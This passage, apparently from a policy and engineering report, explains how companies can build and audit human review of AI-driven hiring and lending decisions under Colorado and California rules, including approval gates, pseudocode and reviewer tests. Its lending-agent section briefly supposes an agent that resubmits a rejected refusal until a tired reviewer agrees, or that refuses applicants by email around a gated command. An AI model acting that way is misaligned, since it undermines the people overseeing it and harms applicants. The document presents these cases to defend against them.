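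There is less evidence about loan officers. About half of the professionals in the European experiment worked in banking, but they lent small sums in a game. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. That conclusion suggests where people are most useful, but it does not measure how many errors they catch.

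The nearest evidence on staff who decide on public benefits comes from research on other public officials. Gaudeul and colleagues cite studies in which decision-makers, including officials, relied on AI selectively, when it supported what they already believed. A caseworker who relied on a tool this way would miss the errors she was inclined to make herself.

### Whether human review is worthless

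Green (2021) argues that people cannot reliably perform the oversight that policies require, so these policies make flawed government algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the damage. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the tool.

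His objection also applies to some rules for private companies. Under California's privacy rules, a business that has a qualified person review a biased tool's decisions can avoid the duties to give notice and offer an appeal, even if the reviewer almost never notices the bias. The objection is weaker against Title VII, because an employer remains liable under that law whatever the reviewer did.

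Green's view has some support from a 2024 analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. But when people alone did better than the AI, adding the AI tended to improve their results. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, so they involved much weaker AI than companies use now.

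Human review can be worthwhile even with a low catch rate when the stakes are high. If a reviewer corrected only 14% of 1,000 wrongful dismissals, 140 people would keep their jobs, and the review would be worth having as long as she seldom overturned sound decisions. But the other 860 people would still lose their jobs wrongly, so her review would not excuse using a bad tool.

The experiments also mostly leave out the kind of review most likely to work. Their reviewers had little or no information that the tool lacked, and nobody told them where to look. Rosa's reviewer in the California warehouse has the supervisor's log, which records a conveyor breakdown that the productivity software did not account for. Elena's reviewer in Colorado has a letter stating that the missed payment was not hers. Checking a specific claim against new evidence is easier than spotting an unknown error among hundreds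 of routine approvals, although none of these studies measured how much this improves reviewers' performance.

Accuracy is only one reason to involve a person. *Better together*, an article on the European Union's AI Act, also connects human oversight with accountability and empathy. A dismissed worker may want someone to hear her explanation and answer for the decision, even if the result stays the same.

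New evidence and a sympathetic listener do little to correct a bias that no one can see in a single file. If a tool slightly prefers one group among equally qualified candidates, a rejected applicant has no error to point to, and a reviewer who reads the whole application may still find nothing wrong with the result.

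## Building an approval gate into a product

What evidence reviewers see and how many cases they handle depend heavily on how a company builds its software. No US law prescribes a design for an approval gate, the step where software waits for a person's decision, so employers and lenders have to design their own. According to Staney, most recruiting teams have never written down what their human review consists of.

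A gate has seven steps, and each can fail:

1. *Classify the action.* The software compares each action with a list of those that need approval. Anything missing from the list goes ahead without review.
2. *Hold it before it takes effect.* If a lender marks an application "declined" and holds only the letter, the applicant may see the new status online before anyone has reviewed it.
3. *Assemble the evidence.* The reviewer needs the documents as well as the tool's output. If a payslip arrives after the software has put the file together, she may decide without it.
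4. *Assign an authorised reviewer.* A queue that gives each case to whoever is free may pick someone who has no power to overturn the result.
5. *Record approval, change or rejection.* The record has to identify the exact version that the reviewer saw. If the software rewrites the reasons afterwards, her approval no longer covers them.
6. *Execute once.* Software often retries after a fault, and may send a second letter or make a second payment.
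7. *Notify the person.* If the reviewer changed the reasons for refusing a loan but the letter still gives the model's reasons, the notice is wrong under federal credit law.

### Deciding which actions need a gate

An action needs a gate if it would deny someone a job, loan or home, take one away, or make the terms much worse. It also matters how hard the action is to reverse. The command's name is a poor guide, because "update status" can do as much harm as "reject".

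| Action | Effect on the person | Gate? |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file or draft reasons | None until someone uses the result | No |
| Ask for a missing document | Usually a short delay | No |
| Close an application because the document never came | Same as a refusal | Yes |
| Offer a loan at a much higher rate | May put the loan out of reach | Yes |
| Hide applicants below a cut-off | Rejects everyone hidden | Yes |
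| Refuse a loan or reject an applicant | Denies access | Yes |
| Approve a loan on the advertised terms | Gives the applicant what she asked for | Optional |

A request from a disabled applicant for a different test should also go to a person, since disability law may require an individual assessment.

Colorado's ADMT Act excludes routine scheduling, customer-service triage and workflow management, but only where they do not materially influence who gets an opportunity. Software that sends low-scoring applicants to a queue that no one reads would not qualify for the exclusion, even if the vendor calls it "routing".

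Developers of products that use AI agents should write the approval rule in ordinary code, so that the agent doesn't decide when it needs permission. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's software for building agents, explains how to require approval for every use of a tool or write a rule that checks the details of each call. One of its examples requires approval for an email only if the subject line contains the word "spam".

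A lender that copied that example could guard its denial command and still have an agent that refuses applicants by ordinary email. To prevent this, the lender can give the agent no general email tool, or hold every message to an applicant until a person approves it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warns that automatic input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that produces the final answer. It advises developers who need to check every tool call to put the check next to the tool that produces the effect.

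### Rejections without a "reject" command

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft gives the example of an employer whose tool picks 10 of 87 applicants to interview. The other 77 are entitled to notices of an adverse outcome, even though the tool only selected applicants and never rejected any. A gate on the "reject" button would not have held any of those 77 cases for approval.

Suppose 1,000 people start an application for a receptionist's job:

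| What happens | People who go no further | Did anyone click "reject"? |
|---|---|---|
| The form closes after a "wrong" answer about weekend work | 120 | No |
| A filter hides CVs that do not mention Excel | 230 | No |
| The recruiter opens only the 100 highest-ranked CVs | 550 | No |
| The recruiter reads those 100 and turns down 85 | 85 | Yes |

The employer interviews 15 people and turns away 985, but only 85 of those, about 9%, go through the "reject" command. The employer can find the other 900 by counting how many people enter and leave each stage and matching every departure to a decision by a named person.

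Deadlines and missing information can hide rejections too. In another of the August draft's examples, an employer drops a job applicant before the interviews because his application is incomplete. The draft would have required the employer to tell him so and list what it still needed.

An employer might argue that a filter is only "search", which Colorado's act excludes from consequential decisions. This argument is more plausible when a recruiter types in a query once than when a saved filter automatically hides every applicant who fails it. The act also treats narrowing the options as influence.

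A product can show a reviewer whom a cut-off rule would exclude and require their approval before the rule hides anyone. A reviewer who saw that the Excel filter would remove 230 people, many of whom had listed "spreadsheets", could quickly fix it. But approving a rule does not amount to considering each person, so it would not count as human involvement under California's privacy rules.

### A lending agent that has to stop before refusing

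Elena's lender in Denver refused her car loan automatically, and she could have waited until late April for a human review. Suppose that the lender instead uses an AI agent with a gate. The agent may read her file, ask her for documents and draft reasons, but it cannot refuse her without an underwriter:

```
NO APPROVAL NEEDED:  read_file, request_document, draft_reasons
APPROVAL NEEDED:     issue_denial

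when the agent calls issue_denial:
    save the documents, score, model version and draft reasons
    assign an underwriter who has power to grant the loan
    set a deadline: 10 days after the complete application arrived
    pause

when the underwriter answers:
    if she has given no written reason: ask again
    if the file has changed: show her the changes and ask again
    record her decision
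    if she refuses the loan:
        send a notice with HER reasons, once per request number
    if she does not:
        block issue_denial for this application
        send the file to the lending desk

when the deadline passes without an answer:
    reassign the request to a supervisor
    do not issue the denial
```

Elena applies on 1 February. On 3 February the agent finds that her score is 150, drafts two reasons (high card balances and a recent missed payment) and calls the denial command. The software pauses. The underwriter opens the credit report and sees that the missed payment is on an account with a different middle name and an address where Elena has never lived.

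Correcting the error still leaves the score below the cut-off, so the underwriter has to decide whether Elena's income and card balances justify a loan. The file goes forward if the underwriter approves it, and if she refuses, she deletes the missed payment from the notice. Either way, Elena does not lose weeks to an error she would otherwise have had to find and challenge herself.

The block on further denials stops an agent from resubmitting a refusal that a reviewer has rejected. LangChain, a framework for building agents, lets a reviewer approve a proposed action, edit it, reject it with feedback or reply to a question. OpenAI's software likewise sends a rejection message back to the model. An agent that receives "the missed payment isn't hers" might otherwise redraft its reasons and propose the same refusal again, until a tired reviewer agrees.

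OpenAI also offers a setting that keeps a tool rejected for the rest of a run, which is one continuous piece of work by the agent. The lender could use it if each run handles one application. The matching "always approve" setting would be dangerous here because, if one run handled 40 applications, an underwriter who chose it for the first refusal would also approve any later refusals in that run.

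### What can go wrong while a request waits

Agent software can pause for a long time. LangGraph, LangChain's system for organising an agent's work, saves the agent's state (a record of its data and progress) and, according to LangChain, waits indefinitely for an answer. OpenAI's software can store the state in a database and later resume the same run. AG-UI's *Interrupts*, part of a protocol that connects agents to the apps people use, instead describes ending the run at the pause and starting a new one with the person's response.

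*Expired requests.* The lender must notify Elena of its decision by 3 March to meet the 30-day federal deadline. Approval requests in the pseudocode expire after 10 days, which leaves a supervisor 20 days to act if the first underwriter is ill.

For cybersecurity agents, OpenAI advises developers to "fail closed" if a review times out, which means that the action does not run. This works well for a proposed dismissal, since the worker keeps her job, but it helps less when someone is waiting for an opportunity. If an employer holds 300 rejections for a recruiter who never opens them, and meanwhile fills the post, those 300 applicants have in effect been rejected without human review. The employer could prevent this by keeping the vacancy open until a person has reviewed the rejections.

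An account freeze poses the opposite problem, because the harm begins as soon as the software acts. A payments company that freezes first and reviews later needs a short deadline, and it should lift or narrow the freeze if a person hasn't confirmed it by then. A narrower freeze might let the customer pay her rent but block large transfers to new recipients.

*Outdated approvals.* Elena might pay off a card while her request waits, or the underwriter might lose her authority to decide. LangChain recommends rechecking the facts after a long pause and confirming that permission still stands before carrying out the action. If the request itself has changed, LangChain advises submitting a new one rather than altering the original. The software may also have changed. OpenAI suggests storing a version number with each paused request so that the right version can finish it. A lender should store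 the scoring model's version too, because Coloradans can ask for it after a refusal.

*Duplicate execution.* When LangGraph resumes, it restarts the interrupted step from the beginning and repeats everything in that step that came before the pause. If the agent orders a credit report and then pauses in the same step, it will order another when the underwriter answers. A fault after the approval can also duplicate an action, for instance if the system sends Elena's notice but crashes before recording that it did. The usual protection is to give each request a unique number and have the mailing system ignore any number it has already processed.

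*Bulk approval.* LangChain bundles several actions that need approval into a single request. This saves time when an agent has three files to edit, but a reviewer who gets 40 loan refusals in one request may be tempted to approve them all with a single click. The lender can bundle the cases and still require a separate answer for each. OpenAI's software lets a reviewer decide some items and leave the rest pending, so she can clear the easy cases without guessing at the hard ones.

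OpenAI's guide also describes settings that let code approve some kinds of action without pausing for a person. The log may then contain an approval that no person gave. An employer that counted such an approval as human involvement would fail all three parts of California's test.

The stored request is sensitive because it may contain Elena's bank statements. OpenAI warns developers that saved state includes the application's own data, and tells them to keep secrets out of it unless they mean to store them. A lender could instead save links to the documents and check each reader's permission when they open one.

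### What the reviewer sees

The sample program in OpenAI's guide shows the agent, the tool and the details of the call, then prompts the user for a yes or no. That is enough for approving a weather lookup, as in the guide's example, but not for an underwriter reviewing a loan refusal.

A better screen would present the case in this order:

1. *Primary documents.* The underwriter first sees the application, payslips, bank statements and credit report, with any item Elena has disputed at the top.
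2. *Her own view.* She records whether she would lend, and why, before she sees the score or the agent's draft reasons.
3. *The output and its limits.* The screen then shows the score, the factors behind it and the cases that the model handles badly, such as income from two part-time jobs. Colorado's act requires developers to tell their customers about known limitations.
4. *The decision.* She chooses between "Refuse the loan" and "Do not refuse the loan". Neither option is selected in advance, and each requires a written reason.

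An "approve" button is ambiguous when the system has proposed denying a loan. Clicking it refuses the loan, but an underwriter working quickly could easily click it meaning to grant the loan.

Agreeing and disagreeing should also take the same effort. If a reviewer can accept the score with one click but needs a form and a manager's signature to override it, every disagreement puts her further behind. Asking for a reason only when she disagrees has the same effect, and leaves no record of why she agreed.

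Having the reviewer record a provisional view before she sees the score is sensible, although there is little experimental support for it. Under Colorado's rules, the score is still presumed to have influenced her, but her recorded view is good evidence for rebutting that presumption. In California, she has to analyse the output if she uses it, so the screen should give her time for that after the score appears.

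Reviewers can fall into writing their reasons by rote. Colorado's August draft called for reasons specific to the evidence, not a description of how the tool generally works. A free-text box lets reviewers give such reasons, whereas a menu may not include the true reason, as happened at the student lender Earnest. The box should start empty, because if it already contains the agent's draft, the quickest way to finish the case is to leave the draft unchanged.

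The screen for a review after a refusal should omit the agent's draft so that the reviewer writes her reasons without it, because Colorado's adopted rules do not let AI assist in that review. The August draft of the rules also called for a reviewer who, where feasible, had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who had. It would have barred management from steering her and required the company to protect her from retaliation. Software that assigns these reviews therefore needs a record of who made the first decision and who reports to whom.

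The August draft matched the type of review to what might have gone wrong:

- *Missing or unsuitable information.* A property company declines to renew a tenant's lease because of past violations of her rental agreement. The tool did not know that investigations had cleared her of some of them. Running it again would not help, so the reviewer has to read the evidence she sends.
- *A possible malfunction.* A shopper applies for a store's credit card at the checkout, and the software turns her down. The reviewer checks that it worked as intended, finds that her credit score was below the card's minimum, and confirms the refusal without examining anything else.

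The review in the store-card example may not satisfy the act, because confirming only that the software applied its cut-off correctly comes close to defaulting to the output. That review is easier to defend if the shopper disputes nothing in her file. If she had sent a letter showing that her credit report was wrong, a reviewer who tested only the software would have missed the error. The screen should therefore show what the person is disputing before it offers a type of review.

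### When a consumer confirms an agent's purchase

The same software can ask a customer to confirm an agent's actions on her behalf. In TanStack's *Tool Approval*, a guide for developers of chat applications, a money transfer waits until the user approves or rejects it in the chat. In CloudWeGo's *Eino Human-in-the-Loop Framework*, an agent asks the user to confirm before it books a ticket.

These pauses are technically similar to the one before Elena's refusal, but the customer is deciding for herself. She knows which flight she wants and bears the consequences if she chooses badly, so she needs no training in fair lending and does not have to be independent of anyone. An underwriter decides about someone who is absent and may never learn what was on the screen.

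A purchase confirmation should therefore focus on the seller, the item, the total price, any repeat charges and whether the buyer can cancel. If the price rises after the buyer confirms, the agent should ask again. Each request should also have a unique number, because a retry could otherwise buy a second ticket. A button labeled "Confirm booking" that also started a paid subscription could be deceptive under the FTC Act.

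A shopper's confirmation of a purchase is not human review of a company's decision about her. Suppose a shopping agent finds a sofa for $1,200 and she agrees to pay in instalments, but the finance company's software then refuses her. No one has reviewed that refusal. Colorado's August draft counted instalment plans as a financial or lending service, so under that definition she could ask the finance company for a human review if its software materially influenced the refusal.

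### Which cases a person should review

A company can send every case to a reviewer, or only the adverse cases, the uncertain ones or a sample. Suppose a lender receives 30,000 applications a year, of which its model would refuse 20,000. In 4,000 cases the score falls between 180 and 220, close to the cut-off of 200. Each review takes 45 minutes, and a full-time reviewer works 2,000 hours a year:

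| Cases reviewed | Reviews a year | Full-time reviewers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | 30,000 | 11.3 | No case goes unreviewed |
| Adverse cases only | 20,000 | 7.5 | Loans the model should have refused |
| Uncertain cases only | 4,000 | 1.5 | Confident mistakes |
| A random 5% sample | 1,500 | 0.6 | 95% of cases |

Having qualified reviewers check every case is the only option that can keep a tool entirely outside California's privacy rules. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, those rules apply to the "provision or denial" of a service, so a landlord whose software accepts tenants automatically is using automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) even if a person checks every rejection. Consumer lenders have less to gain, because California mostly exempts their data. The main danger is that reviewers will rush. With five reviewers instead of eleven, each file would get about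 20 minutes, and the company would have to show that this was enough.

Reviewing only adverse decisions suits a law aimed at a particular harm. An employer that checks every proposed dismissal or disciplinary measure can meet the human corroboration requirement in California's SB 947 without reviewing pay rises. In Colorado, the review gives a company evidence to rebut the presumption in the cases where that evidence matters most, since only people with an adverse outcome can ask for disclosure and reconsideration. It also lets a lender focus on the decisions where a mistake hurts an applicant.

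*Reviewing only uncertain cases* is much cheaper and makes good use of human judgement, since a little extra evidence can change a close decision. But it would have missed Elena, because the wrong data gave her a score of 150, far below the band. A lender can reduce this risk by treating cases with doubtful data as uncertain, for instance by sending a file to a person whenever a name or address on the credit report doesn't match the application. An employer could not rely on this option under SB 947, because even a dismissal that the software recommends with great confidence needs a human check.

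Reviewing a sample of cases, such as one in twenty, can reveal how often the model is wrong, but it does not help a person whose case is not in the sample. It therefore cannot meet a rule that requires review of each decision. Sampling is most useful for cases nobody would otherwise review, such as the 550 receptionist applications ranked too low for the recruiter to open.

Many companies will do best with a mixture. Elena's lender could have underwriters review refusals near the cut-off, refusals with conflicting data, and a random sample of the rest. It could use fixed rules to refuse the simplest cases, such as an applicant too young to sign a contract, once someone has checked the rule and the age in the file.

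None of these gates replaces review on request. If the software materially influenced a decision to refuse a Coloradan, that person can still ask for reconsideration, even if an underwriter approved the refusal beforehand.

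## Recording and testing the review

A company that has people approve automated decisions may have to prove years later that its reviewers did more than click "approve". It needs to record what the reviewer did for each decision and test the whole process to see whether reviews catch mistakes.

Colorado's ADMT Act requires deployers to keep the records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for at least three years after a decision. It gives version identifiers and changelogs as examples but does not list what a record of human review should contain. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have required companies to keep specific details of any review that a person requested after a refusal. These were the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the times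 of the review, the evidence available to the reviewer, the reviewer's access to information about the tool, and the reviewer's decision and written justification.

### One decision, field by field

A similar record is useful for an ordinary decision. Daniel, the applicant for a bookkeeping job, had a match score of 41, and the retailer's recruiter rejected him after an interview. His record might look like this:

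| Field | Entry for Daniel | Legal question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool version | Version 4.1, with the settings in use on 12 January 2027 | Which software influenced the decision, and whom else did it affect? |
| Output | 41 out of 100, with the main factors; recruiter saw it at 10:02 | Does Colorado's presumption of material influence apply? |
| Evidence opened | CV, work history, interview notes | Did she analyse anything besides the score? |
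| Reviewer | Name, job, training on this tool | Did she understand the output and the work? |
| Authority | Could advance any applicant without permission | Could she have decided otherwise? |
| Time | 6 minutes on the CV, 30 on the interview | Did she have the time she reasonably needed? |
| Decision | Rejected on 14 January | Was there an adverse outcome, and when is the disclosure due? |
| Reason | Could not explain how to reconcile two accounts | Was the reason related to the job, and did she apply it to everyone? |
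| Later correction | 2 March: software had missed two years' experience; new score 58; rejection confirmed because of the interview | Did the retailer fix the error and reconsider? |

The field "evidence opened" is stricter than the draft's "evidence available", because a list of 12 available documents does not show that the recruiter looked at any of them. A log of opened documents does not prove that she read them, so the reason she gives matters most. A reason that mentions Daniel's trouble with the two accounts could only have come from the interview, whereas "not a strong fit" could have come from the score.

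The record should list the factors behind the tool's output separately from the recruiter's reasons. In the comment published in Contestability, Thornhill distinguishes the factors that generated an output from the institution's reasons for acting on it. Daniel would need his old payslips to challenge a score that left out two years of work, but they would not help him challenge the recruiter's conclusions from the interview.

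The company should record each correction as a new entry and keep the old one. If the retailer replaced the 41 with a 58, no one could tell what the recruiter had seen. The company should also link each fact to its source. Under the August draft, if a company got data from someone other than the applicant and had no documents to support it, the applicant's word that the data was wrong would have been enough.

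The recruiter should write down her reason when she decides, because one she writes in March, after Daniel complains, is much easier to dismiss as an excuse. According to Crenshaw, Colorado's October draft accepted "contemporaneous evidence" for rebutting the presumption, and Thornhill, who wanted stronger rights for applicants, also asked for contemporaneous records.

The three-year rule applies only to companies whose tools materially influence decisions. A retailer that believes its recruiters decide independently may therefore conclude that it has no duty to keep Daniel's record, even though that record is its best evidence of their independence. For its California jobs, the state's employment regulations require it to keep the system's data for four years regardless.

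### Whether the reviewers had enough time

An investigator can check the retailer's account of its reviews with simple arithmetic, even without a log. Suppose that its software recommends 1,400 rejections a month across all its vacancies, and that reading an application properly takes six minutes:

- At six minutes each, the reviews take 8,400 minutes, or 140 hours a month.
- At thirty seconds each, they take 700 minutes, or just under 12 hours.

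If the retailer budgeted 35 hours a month for this work, its recruiters had an average of 90 seconds per application. The gap between 35 and 140 hours suggests they skipped some files or skimmed most of them.

The retailer may have an innocent explanation. Perhaps 600 of the 1,400 applicants lacked a licence that the job requires, which a recruiter can confirm in thirty seconds. Those cases would take 5 hours and the other 800 would take 80, and the total of 85 hours is still more than twice the budget. The retailer would therefore have to show either that its recruiters worked unbudgeted hours or that six minutes per review is too high an estimate. It can settle the second point by timing a few dozen careful reviews.

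Timestamps for each decision are more informative than an average review time. An average of six minutes could combine long reviews in the morning with 200 approvals in the last half hour of the day. A long review time is weaker evidence that a recruiter read an application than a short one is that she didn't, because she can leave a CV open while she eats lunch but cannot read a four-page application in five seconds.

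Many employers may never have estimated the hours. Staney writes that recruiting teams tracked how fast they worked but never how they decided. He also cites a JobAssist survey of nearly 5,000 workers. Of those who used several AI systems, 59% said that delegating to the systems and managing them had become a meaningful part of their job, but only 24% said this work appeared in their job description or performance goals.

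### Why an override rate proves little

Suppose the retailer's recruiters overturn 14 of the 1,400 recommended rejections, an override rate of 1%. At least three different situations would produce that figure:

| Situation | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overturned | Right ones overturned | Wrongful rejections left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, attentive recruiters | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
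| Poor tool, inattentive recruiters | 140 | 14 | 0 | 126 |
| Poor tool, recruiters overturn at random | 140 | 1 | 13 | 139 |

The override rate equals *c* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is again the tool's error rate, and *c* and *f* are the shares of its wrong and right results, respectively, that reviewers overturn. The override rate alone is therefore not enough to calculate all three values.

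The law nevertheless gives overrides some weight. A decision that departs from the output is one way to rebut Colorado's presumption, and the Colorado Department of Law proposed in August that a full reversal "indicates that human review was meaningful". A reversal shows that the reviewer had the power to disagree, but not that she was right. An employer could also produce evidence of meaningful review by telling its recruiters to overturn a few cases a month.

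Changes in the override rate are more informative. If recruiters overturned 5% of the tool's recommendations before the retailer cut their hours and 1% afterwards, the rate probably fell because they had less time for review, not because the tool improved. If the rate fell when the retailer installed version 4.2, the new version may make better recommendations or present them more persuasively.

### Planting known mistakes in the queue

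A better test is to give reviewers recommendations that the company knows to be wrong, and count how many they overturn. Anthropic's study of coding approvals used this method when it slipped a dangerous command into each tester's session. An employer could do it as follows:

1. *Build the cases.* Experienced recruiters write applications from fictional people who are clearly qualified, and attach a low score and a recommendation to reject. They also write some that the tool is right to reject, because otherwise a reviewer who overturned everything would get a perfect result.
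2. *Mix them in.* The software adds perhaps 20 of the wrong recommendations to a month's queue of 1,400. Reviewers know that the company runs tests, but not which cases are tests.
3. *Block the consequences.* A hidden label stops the software from sending letters or filling interview slots for these cases, and keeps them out of the hiring statistics.
4. *Count and explain.* The company records how many mistakes each reviewer caught, and shows her the ones she missed.

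The cases should be fictional because planting a false score in a real application could cost that person the job if the label failed.

If the reviewer catches none of the 20, her true catch rate is probably very low. Someone who catches a share *c* of mistakes misses all *n* test cases with probability (1 − *c*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 20 cases, that probability falls to 5% when *c* is about 14%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that she catches fewer than about 14% of such mistakes. The limit depends heavily on the number of cases:

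| Planted mistakes, all missed | Catch rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |

If five recruiters share the 20 cases, each sees only four. A recruiter who misses all four could still usually catch half of the tool's mistakes, so the company should judge the team on its combined result and not punish individual recruiters for theirs. Twenty cases are also too few to measure a moderate catch rate precisely. If the team catches 10, its true rate could be from about 27% to 73%.

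These figures apply only to mistakes like the planted ones. A score of 12 for a chartered accountant is easy to spot, and a team that catches every such error may still miss an applicant whose experience the software undercounted by two years. The company can base its test cases on errors that applicants have already reported.

### Second opinions and differences between groups

Planted cases cannot reveal mistakes that no one at the company has thought of. To look for those, a second recruiter can decide a random sample of real applications without seeing the score or the first recruiter's decision. At six minutes each, 100 applications take ten hours.

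Suppose the second recruiter would have advanced 12 of 100 applicants whom the tool and the first recruiter rejected. If the sample is typical, the two recruiters would disagree about roughly 165 of the month's rejections. Some of those disagreements would be matters of taste, since two careful people can read the same CV differently. A third person could decide which of the 12 rejections were clear mistakes, and the company should reconsider those applicants while the jobs are still open.

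The retailer should also compare how often recruiters overturn the tool's recommendations to reject people from different groups. Suppose the tool recommends rejecting 700 men and 700 women, and recruiters overturn the recommendation for 35 of the men (5%) and 14 of the women (2%). The gap is about three standard deviations, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The recruiters may be favouring men, or the tool may have made more mistakes about men. To find out, the retailer has to compare men and women with similar qualifications, much as bank examiners compare borrowers with similar scores.

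Equal override rates can also be misleading. If the tool wrongly rejected 70 of the women and 14 of the men, and recruiters reversed 14 rejections in each group, both override rates would be 2%, but even if every reversal was correct, 56 women and no men would still be wrongly rejected. Blind second reviews could reveal this difference if the sample includes enough people from each group.

### The dispute over how much to record

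Businesses objected to the burden of the records Colorado proposed to require. Seyfarth described human review under the August draft as "a staffed, documented process". AFSA complained that lenders might have two months or less to build that process, including its training, tracking and documentation.

The decision record need not cost much, because software can fill in most of the fields. If writing a reason adds one minute to each of 1,400 reviews, the retailer's reviewers will spend about 23 more hours a month on them. Hiring enough people to read the applications costs far more.

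Crenshaw argued that the October draft went beyond the statute, which he said requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. But the statute's definition also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not default to the output. A company could hardly prove either without some record of what the reviewer read and why she decided as she did.

He had a better argument about tracing data. The October draft required companies to name each source of personal data and presumed that they knew where their vendors had obtained it. An employer that buys a screening tool cannot record those sources unless the vendor cooperates, and Seyfarth expected companies to need new commitments from their vendors.

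Crenshaw also opposed giving people their scores on request, because competitors or fraudsters could use them to work out how a model behaves. The risk is real for a fraud score, which a criminal could test repeatedly with different false details, but much smaller for Daniel's match score. Zweifel-Keegan explains that California already gives people access to the specific output if its ADMT rules apply.

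### What monitoring costs reviewers and employers

The record also lets the employer monitor the recruiter, since it shows how long she spent on each file, which documents she skipped and how she did on the tests. If every recruiter misses the planted mistakes, the likely cause is the workload or the screen, and disciplining one recruiter would not fix either. From July 2027, SB 947 would require a California employer to have a person corroborate a decision to dismiss her if the decision was based primarily on software that had scored her reviews as careless.

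Applicants also lose some privacy, because a full record may combine medical details from an accommodation request with a recruiter's candid remarks, and comparing groups requires data on race or sex. The company can store that data separately, hide it from reviewers and delete the whole record when the legally required retention period ends.

In a lawsuit, the plaintiff can demand the company's records of its reviews and tests. A log showing that reviews took twenty seconds would help the plaintiff, and so would a test in which recruiters caught no errors. Attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, but it seldom covers records that a company creates in its ordinary work. A company also generally cannot withhold the results of a test it relies on in its defence. Keeping no records is hardly safer, because Colorado puts the burden of rebuttal on the employer.

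Reviewers may also learn to make the log look right without reviewing properly. If the software flags reviews shorter than three minutes, a recruiter can open a CV, answer her email for three minutes and then record a decision. If her manager expects a 2% override rate, she can overturn 28 of the 1,400 recommendations without reading any of them. Tests with planted mistakes are harder to cheat because she has to find the problem in the file, but a team that learns to recognise the test cases can read those carefully and rush the rest. The employer can check for this by comparing the team's test results with blind second reviews of real applications.
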